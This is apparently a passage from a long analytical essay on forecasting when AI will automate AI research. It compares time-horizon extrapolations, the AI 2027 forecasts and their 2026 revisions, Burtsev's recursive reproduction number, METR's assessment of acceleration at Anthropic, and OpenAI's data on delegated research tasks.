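| 4 months at first, each a tenth shorter than the last | 21 | 33 |

The two constant rates are close to METR's recent and long-run figures. In the four rows, which count from May 2026, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours between February 2028 and June 2030.

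If the starting horizon is wrong by ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3, the date moves by 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the faster constant rate of four months per doubling. Using seven months per doubling instead moves the date by 21 months. An error in the level matters much less than an error in the rate, as with Kurzweil's brain estimate.

The bottom row is different because the growth is hyperbolic. Its doubling times add up to 40 months, at which point the horizon becomes infinite. Making the target a thousand times higher adds only a year. The starting point hardly matters either, since if AI's horizon were 16 seconds instead of 16 hours, it would still reach 2,000 hours in under three years. The choice of this curve therefore largely determines the date, however hard AI research is and however good AI already is at it.

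### AI 2027 and the super-exponential curve

This curve was part of the best-known recent forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. Co-author Eli Lifland says in an AXRP interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. The authors later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year at publication, and that their medians were somewhat later. The most likely year can be earlier than the median if the probability has a long tail of later dates.

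The forecast behind the scenario had two stages. The forecasters first estimated when AI would be able to do the work of a company's best programmers, a milestone they called the superhuman coder. One of their methods was to extend METR's horizon trend, and they gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last. They then estimated how long AI would take to acquire a researcher's other skills, with AI itself speeding up the work.

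Critics who examined the code objected that the early dates depended on this assumption, which had little support in the data. METR's comparison of curves supports their objection, at least for models released before the scenario was published.

The main argument for the curve is that if AI eventually matches people at tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, so at some stage the horizon must grow faster than any exponential. But this doesn't establish when the curve starts to bend, or why each doubling should take 10 percent less time than the last rather than 2 percent. A skeptic might also dispute that AI will eventually match people at every length.

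The same team, the AI Futures Project, released a more elaborate model in December 2025. It uses the horizon to estimate how much effective computing power is needed for an *automated coder*, an AI so useful for programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. The model then projects when the company will have that much computing power, allowing for AI's help with the research.

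The forecasts still depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 parameters in the AI Futures Model. One of them sets whether successive doublings of the horizon get easier, and changing it could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters and predicts 99 percent automation of AI research in about 2032. A model with fewer parameters is easier to check, but its remaining assumptions could still be wrong.

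### Replacing the horizon with a measure of usefulness

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) largely accept the criticism, writing that the horizon method has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or even whether any finite horizon is enough, and disagreements about the super-exponential curve lead to vastly different dates.

Their preferred replacement is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They subtract 1, so that zero means no speed-up, and assume that the result grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20 for the automated coder. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder would arrive in about May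 2028.

The date this method gives still depends on a trend, though the trend need not be super-exponential. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which the August update derives from surveys of Anthropic's employees, the automated coder arrives around November 2027. With five-month doublings and a starting uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered a rough lower bound for present uplift, the date is spring 2030. The method is especially hard to apply to small uplifts, since the difference between 1.04 and 1.08 is a whole doubling.

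The forecasters also extrapolated the revenue of the leading AI company, assuming that a certain level of revenue would indicate an automated coder. Kokotajlo was struck that horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same answer. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same person chose the inputs for all three. The forecasters say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been biased toward their existing views.

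They also compared events with their 2025 scenario and found that progress had run at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace. At 75 percent, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027. This method also depends on a trend, since it assumes that progress will continue at the same fraction of the scenario's pace.

The forecasters adjust their models' output using their own judgment. For the superhuman coder, the original model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028, but Lifland chose 2030 to allow for mistakes he hadn't found. By August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, lowered his model's 70 percent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 percent for a similar reason.

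### Revisions during 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, moved Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the team's forecasts slightly earlier again. The forecasts changed most in November, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice its historical pace, mostly because of help from AI.

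Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. In their model, the chance of an effect this large by November had been less than 4 percent, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team. All of them now expect a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. This milestone is closer than the automated coder to the threshold in the threshold argument, because it covers all of AI research.

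They reached their dates by several routes:

| Method | Date of the superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend researchers' reported speed-up exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks automated at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in research speed-up per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
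| Keep only simulations that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

The methods based on research judgment, reported speed-up and the share of automated tasks leave out any further acceleration from automation. They are plain extrapolations by people who expect an intelligence explosion, but they don't depend on the explosion having started. The simulations include feedback from AI to AI research, and they give the earliest date.

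Keeping only the matching simulations is reasonable if the model is basically sound and the world happened to follow one of its less likely paths, but less reasonable if the model is wrong, because the remaining simulations share its errors. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the surprise but reached no strong conclusion. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later.

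NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also moved his most likely year for full self-improvement from 2028 to 2027. He relied partly on a test in which AI's skill at choosing and interpreting experiments had doubled about every three months since December 2025. The test doesn't cover choosing which problems to study. He also pointed to mathematical results that looked creative, which are evidence about ability but not a trend.

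In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He thinks much of the November revision was overdue, since the companies had already been describing their faster pace. He also worries that some people are now overreacting. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes many premises of these forecasts as hotly contested. Outsiders can't check the most important evidence because Anthropic removed most of it from METR's published report.

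Lifland's median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher has moved from about 2030 to 2027. If one report can move a forecast by about three years, the earlier date was very uncertain, and the new one may be too.

### Shorter horizons on real research tasks

Data from inside AI companies suggest that AI can complete only much shorter tasks than some forecasts imply. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates the length of real research tasks that AI completes with 80 percent success. His estimate is about nine minutes at Google and, after adjusting for unclear tasks and faulty tools, sixteen minutes at OpenAI. Estimates that extend METR's measurements are 33 times the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario is more than 100 times too high.

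If the gap stays constant at a factor of 33, it would only delay the predicted crossing by about five doublings, or 22 months at METR's recent pace. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the delay will keep growing, though four months is a short period from which to infer a slower trend.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives a much smaller gap, estimating that horizons on companies' internal tasks are only two or three times shorter than on METR's test and that the gap isn't growing quickly. Part of the disagreement comes from the required success rate, which is 50 percent at Redwood and 80 percent in Naam's comparison. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded at 46 percent of tasks that take a person two to four hours, so the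 50 percent horizon is probably not far from that range. They succeeded much more often at monitoring training runs than at writing code to serve models. When success varies this much by type of work, requiring an 80 percent success rate can cut the horizon from hours to minutes.

Redwood also finds that on programming tasks whose results are easy to check, the horizon is about 20 times longer than on METR's test. An AI can therefore have a horizon of minutes, hours or weeks, depending on the work and the reliability required. To predict when the threshold will be crossed, a forecaster needs to know which of these horizons limits AI research as a whole. If it is the horizon on hard-to-check tasks, the date depends on the slowest trend.

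### Dates without a trend

Expert surveys can produce forecasts without specifying a growth curve. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. When Grace and colleagues instead asked about the full automation of every occupation, the date for a 50 percent chance was 2116. Machines that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the gap of nearly 70 years suggests that the wording strongly affected the answers. Respondents may also have extrapolated from past trends, in which case their forecasts still depend on an unstated assumption about growth.

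Another approach is to use base rates. A simple version, Laplace's rule of succession, estimates the chance of a first success from the number of failures so far. If research on AI began in 1956 and has failed to produce a machine that surpasses human researchers in each of the 70 years since, the chance of success within the next *n* years is

n / (71 + n)

This method gives a 12 percent chance by 2036 and a 50 percent chance by 2097. In 2021, Davidson used a more careful method of the same kind and put the chance of human-level AI by 2036 at about 8 percent.

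The rule does not assume exponential growth, but it also does not account for progress in AI, so it would give the same forecast if the machines of 2026 were no better than those of 1956. The forecast depends heavily on the starting year. Counting from 2012, when neural networks began to win image recognition contests, instead of 1956 moves the 50 percent date from 2097 to 2041. The range is also wide. With the 1956 start, there is a 10 percent chance of success by 2034 and a 10 percent chance that it comes after 2665.

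## Measurements of AI's effect on AI research in 2026

AI already does part of AI research, so although forecasters usually treat the threshold as a future date, laboratories might be able to detect the crossing as it happens if they knew what to measure. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines the threshold by the strength of the feedback, comparing how strongly better AI speeds up AI research with how quickly further progress gets harder. "Surpassing humans" is too vague to measure because it depends on which humans and which tasks.

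### The recursive reproduction number

Burtsev measures AI's research capability on a logarithmic scale. Capability rises by 1 when the cost of doing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard falls to about 37 percent of its earlier level. His model then uses three quantities:

- The recursive gain, a, is how strongly a small rise in capability increases the productivity of later AI research, if developers can use all of the extra help.
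- Operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. It lies between 0 and 1.
- Frontier hardness, σ, is how quickly research productivity falls as capability rises, with AI's help held constant.

The recursive reproduction number is

R = χa / σ

R works like the reproduction number of a disease, the average number of people each patient infects. If R is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds of development, and if it is below 1, the improvement's effect fades.

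Suppose σ is 2, χ is 0.5 and capability rises by 0.1. If a is 3, R is 0.75. AI's extra help raises research productivity by 16 percent, but harder problems cut it by 18 percent, so research ends up about 5 percent slower. If a is 6, R is 1.5. The extra help then raises productivity by 35 percent, while harder problems still cut it by 18 percent, so research ends up about 11 percent faster.

If AI does all the research, with no losses or delays, R equals λ/β, the returns to software research that Eth and Davidson estimate. Burtsev's version also covers laboratories where people still do much of the work.

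The crossing need not happen at any particular level of capability, because R also depends on how a laboratory works. Two laboratories could have the same AI system, with a = 4 and σ = 2, but different values of R. If the first tests AI-generated ideas within days and puts the good ones into its next model, its χ might be 0.8, which makes R 1.6. If ideas at the second wait for reviewers and computers, and many are never used, its χ might be 0.3, which makes R 0.6. People can stay closely involved even at the first laboratory, as long as they evaluate the AI's work quickly.

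Companies can also cross the threshold of 1 together when neither would alone. Suppose R is 0.7 at each of two companies, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's improvements through published papers, shared tools or staff who change jobs. Their combined R is 1.1.

The speed of progress alone doesn't show whether R is above 1. In Burtsev's basic model, a company that doubles its research effort makes progress twice as fast, but R stays the same because ideas also get harder to find twice as fast. R can also be above 1 without fast progress. If R is 1.05 and σ is 2, a rise of 0.1 in capability speeds up research by only 1 percent, too little to distinguish from ordinary variation.

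### A finite runway and a limit on speed

Burtsev simulates several strengths of feedback. Capability starts at 0 and approaches a limit of 1, with artificial general intelligence (AGI, broad competence at important tasks) at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. χ rises from 0.5 toward 1 as AI improves, while σ starts at 2 and grows without bound as capability nears 1. Without feedback, AGI takes 24 years, a figure he chose to fit expert surveys. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formula.

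| Recursive gain | Peak value of R | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

No one has measured the recursive gain, so the years illustrate how the model behaves and are not forecasts. But the table shows that feedback can matter without crossing the threshold. In the second row, R never comes close to 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In the third row, R is above 1 only while capability is between about 0.11 and 0.30, so the self-amplifying phase ends before the simulation reaches AGI.

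Burtsev calls the distance left before the limit the recursive runway. R always falls below 1 near the end of the runway, because σ grows without bound while the gain doesn't. A scientific breakthrough could move the limit outward and start another self-amplifying phase. In this model, as in Ord's, an explosion is therefore possible even if growth levels off.

The length of the development cycle also limits how fast the explosion can go. However much research a laboratory does, the effect of a small improvement can multiply by at most R per cycle. This is a growth rate of ln R / τ, where τ is the delay before the improvement appears in a successor system. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes half a year, the effect grows at most 2.25-fold a year. With two-month cycles, the limit is about 11-fold.

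To find out whether R is above 1, a laboratory would have to estimate the gain and the hardness over several development cycles. A faster rise in test scores would not be enough to show that R is above 1.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed measurement of 2026 comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR examined test scores for released and unreleased models, records of training computation and staffing, and employee surveys. It also interviewed about 15 employees.

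The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it had been from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

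METR's result depends on which models and methods it includes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across methods, and 1.4 when the data include other companies' models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier published an estimate of 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. An estimate based only on public models would therefore show less acceleration.

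Naam cites a rule of thumb that each five-point gain on Epoch AI's index corresponds to a doubling of the time horizon at 80 percent success. If the rule holds for Anthropic's version of the index, a straight line on the index corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, and METR's figure of 1.9 means that the horizon kept growing exponentially, but at about twice the earlier rate. Super-exponential growth would require the rate to keep rising, which a single change of slope can't establish.

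METR also tried to find the cause, which comes closer to measuring the feedback. It tentatively estimates that AI's help accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, and its interviews and surveys were consistent with AI doubling the pace. Employees told METR that AI mostly assists human researchers and contributes little on its own.

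The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* (2026) reports that, in informal polls, employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double the figure from a few months earlier. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered with little effort and faster employees don't make the whole company proportionally faster. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024, but Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, points out that coding is only part of research. Assuming that the code was as good as before, each researcher's output more than doubled in all of Kwa's models, though some of his colleagues disagree.

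Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion about the cause, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

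The removed material also included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. But it was not confident in this conclusion, and its understanding changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz suggests in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full report.

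### Other explanations for the speed-up

AI progress had already sped up once, when AI was much less useful for research. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI later found acceleration in three of four measures. Two straight lines fitted best, with the line for reasoning models two to three times as steep as the line for other models, but several accelerating curves fitted some measures about as well.

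*nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that Anthropic's acceleration may be a delayed version of the 2024 break, which came mainly from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's own scores showed no break in 2024 but one of similar size in late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and nobody had credited the first speed-up to AI's help. METR partly agrees. It thinks causes other than AI's help probably played a large role in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since. It also acknowledges that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look more impressive.

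A single large model could also explain part of the change. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a one-time jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, fits the data quite well. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the acceleration to faster growth in spending and other inputs, though their analysis does not determine AI's share.

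If Anthropic was only late in adopting reasoning models, its scores in 2027 should continue along the new line. If AI's contribution is growing, the line should get steeper with each generation of models, unless new ideas get harder to find fast enough to offset this.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers METR's findings strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an intelligence explosion will follow. He divides the feedback loop into three links.

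He now thinks the first link, from better AI to more research labor, is much stronger than he had believed. The second link is from more labor to more total research effort. The pace of progress doubled without a shortage of computing power, which he says rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks, but a shortage could still develop later. He considers the third link, from more effort to better AI, slightly stronger than before because reinforcement learning made some recent progress easier. Anyone who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise this third estimate further, since something else must have made research more productive. He concludes that it remains uncertain whether an explosion will happen.

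The doubled pace is not conclusive. Suppose AI's help was negligible a year ago and now makes research 1.7 times as fast, the effect Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's report. Meanwhile, ideas have become harder to find, and the company has hired more people and bought more computers.

| Effect on the pace of progress | Ideas somewhat harder | Ideas much harder |
|---|---|---|
| AI's help | 1.7 times | 1.7 times |
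| Harder ideas | 0.7 times | 0.5 times |
| More staff and computing power | 1.68 times | 2.35 times |
| All together | 2 times | 2 times |
| Recursive reproduction number | 1.5 | 0.77 |

The last row is the logarithm of AI's effect divided by the logarithm of the slowdown from harder ideas, for example ln 1.7 / ln (1/0.7). An observer who knew that the pace had doubled and exactly how much AI had helped still could not distinguish the two cases. In the right column, progress would slow if the company stopped expanding its other inputs.

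### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares two of the company's statements about it. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic said it believed, with some uncertainty, that this model had not met the threshold. In a securities filing the next day, it announced that the company had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company expects its research to go.

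The announcement is therefore partly a forecast. It shows that Anthropic takes a doubling seriously enough to apply its own rules, but it doesn't report a new observation that AI has doubled the pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible, based on the observed evidence, that the models of 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

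This threshold also differs from Burtsev's. AI could double the pace of research while R stays at 0.75, if each further gain in ability raises the difficulty of finding new ideas more than it raises researchers' productivity. Progress would then be faster but would not amplify itself. A company could also have an R above 1 long before AI had doubled its pace of research.

### Success rates at OpenAI

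OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration*, estimates that when its researchers delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 46 percent of them, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. According to OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged success and estimated how long each task would take a person. The estimates exclude tasks whose outcome was unclear.

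These figures are shares of the tasks that researchers chose to delegate, not of all research. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. The success rate will understate agents' improvement if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents get better, and overstate it if researchers learn which tasks suit an agent.

The average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 72 percent of technical questions, but at only 29 percent of tasks that involved building environments for training and testing models and 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. High-level planning made up very little of what agents wrote between January and August. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' time and become the bottleneck. This is the problem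 Chollet described, and it means that the average could rise much more than the pace of research.

In the six months before the September report, people also had to intervene at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable time to fix.

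*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, describes a survey in which OpenAI asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their best coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team or 30 percent of its computing power. If 60 percent of a team with agents can do as much as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive, far below the twelvefold figure from Anthropic's polls. Both figures rest on opinions, but OpenAI's question made people weigh the agents against something else they valued.

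In the same survey, researchers who work on safety, or on training after a model's main training run, credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Some who work on the main training run said they had developed solutions together with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ideas.

OpenAI also tracks the quality of its models, which shows weaker signs of AI's effect. Its version of Epoch AI's index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. If the two versions are comparable, the rate of improvement has increased by about 17 percent.

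A second internal measure, which tracks how accurately a model predicts the next word fragment in text it has never seen, rose more sharply. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), progress on this measure accelerated steeply in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term research and investment in computing, and only partly to automation. METR gives AI most of the credit for progress at Anthropic. The two companies may differ, or OpenAI and METR may be dividing the credit differently, and no published data can show which.

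### Research judgment

Company records don't separate AI's skill from the effects of the tools, staff and computers around it. The test that Anthropic's Jack Clark cited tracks one skill, choosing and interpreting experiments, so it measures a trend in ability rather than AI's effect on AI research.

Better judgment about experiments could still strengthen the feedback. Critics of Eth and Davidson expect a shortage of computing power for experiments to hold back an intelligence explosion. The shortage would be less severe if an AI could learn as much as the best human researchers while using half the computing power. A laboratory would benefit only if the AI also needed less computing power for the laboratory's own problems and the discoveries led to better models.

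OpenAI's researchers still seem to have better judgment than AI agents. TechRadar lists research judgment and experiment planning among the agents' weaknesses. According to the Russian news report, OpenAI's researchers consider themselves better than AI at choosing promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One of them, who works on the main training run, was not at all sure this advantage would last.

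These are opinions from one company at one moment, so they don't show a trend or provide an estimate of the feedback. But the weakness they describe matters for operational closure, because if AI systems can't recognize which results are good, people have to check them. χ will stay low if people can't check results as fast as AI systems produce them.

### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from leading AI companies, universities and other organizations for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a gradual path in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes on more of the research. Their predictions diverged beyond that point, and academics were more skeptical of explosive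 growth than researchers at the companies.

The interviews took place in August and September 2025, before the measurements from METR and OpenAI, so the answers may be out of date. The sample is also small and selective. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and about 14 percent agreed. They found seven participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. People who already took the idea seriously may have been more likely to accept.

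The interviewers defined an intelligence explosion as AI developing better AI, "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth". This combines two growth assumptions, because growth is faster than exponential if each round brings the same proportional gain in less time than the one before. Two researchers could both accept this definition while expecting very different growth curves, so their agreement that an explosion is possible is weak evidence of how fast it would be.

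These views are evidence of what informed people expect, but they don't measure a trend, a share of automated work or the feedback. They suggest that the feedback may become harder for outsiders to observe. Of the 20 participants with a clear view on whether companies would release models that can do AI research, half expected companies to keep them for internal use and a fifth expected public release. The usual reasons for expecting internal use were that a public model would help competitors and that serving customers would take computing power away from research.

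### The missing measurements

The published evidence from 2026 includes trends in ability, success rates on delegated tasks and one outside estimate of how much AI speeds up a company. These don't directly measure how each gain in AI's ability changes the size of the next, which we would need to know to estimate Burtsev's number.

| Quantity | Closest published evidence | Measurement still needed |
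|---|---|---|
| Recursive gain | METR's estimate of AI's share in Anthropic's speed-up | Progress by similar teams with and without the newest AI |
| Operational closure | OpenAI's success rates on delegated tasks | Share of AI-generated improvements that reach the next model |
| Frontier hardness | Older estimates of returns to software research | Progress per unit of effort, with AI's help held constant |
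| Delay | None | Time from a better model to better research to its successor |
| Transfer between companies | None | How much one company's advance speeds up another |

A laboratory could measure the recursive gain by giving a new model to half of its teams, chosen at random, a few months before the others. It would compare how much each half improved the next model, rather than how much code each half wrote or how productive people felt. A single trial would measure the gain for one generation of models, and repeating it with each new model would show whether the gain is rising.

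Frontier hardness is more difficult to measure because AI's help and the difficulty of research change together. A company could keep a few teams on last year's AI and computing budget. If those teams achieved 30 percent less than the year before, the drop would be a rough estimate of how much harder the problems had become. But restricting them would slow the company relative to its competitors, and the teams would still learn from colleagues who used newer models, so the estimate would understate the increase in difficulty.

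Anthropic could start with data it already has. METR had access to the company's history of algorithmic efficiency, its staff numbers, and the company's own attribution of progress to particular employees. With several years of these figures, outside economists could estimate how quickly research was getting harder before AI helped much.
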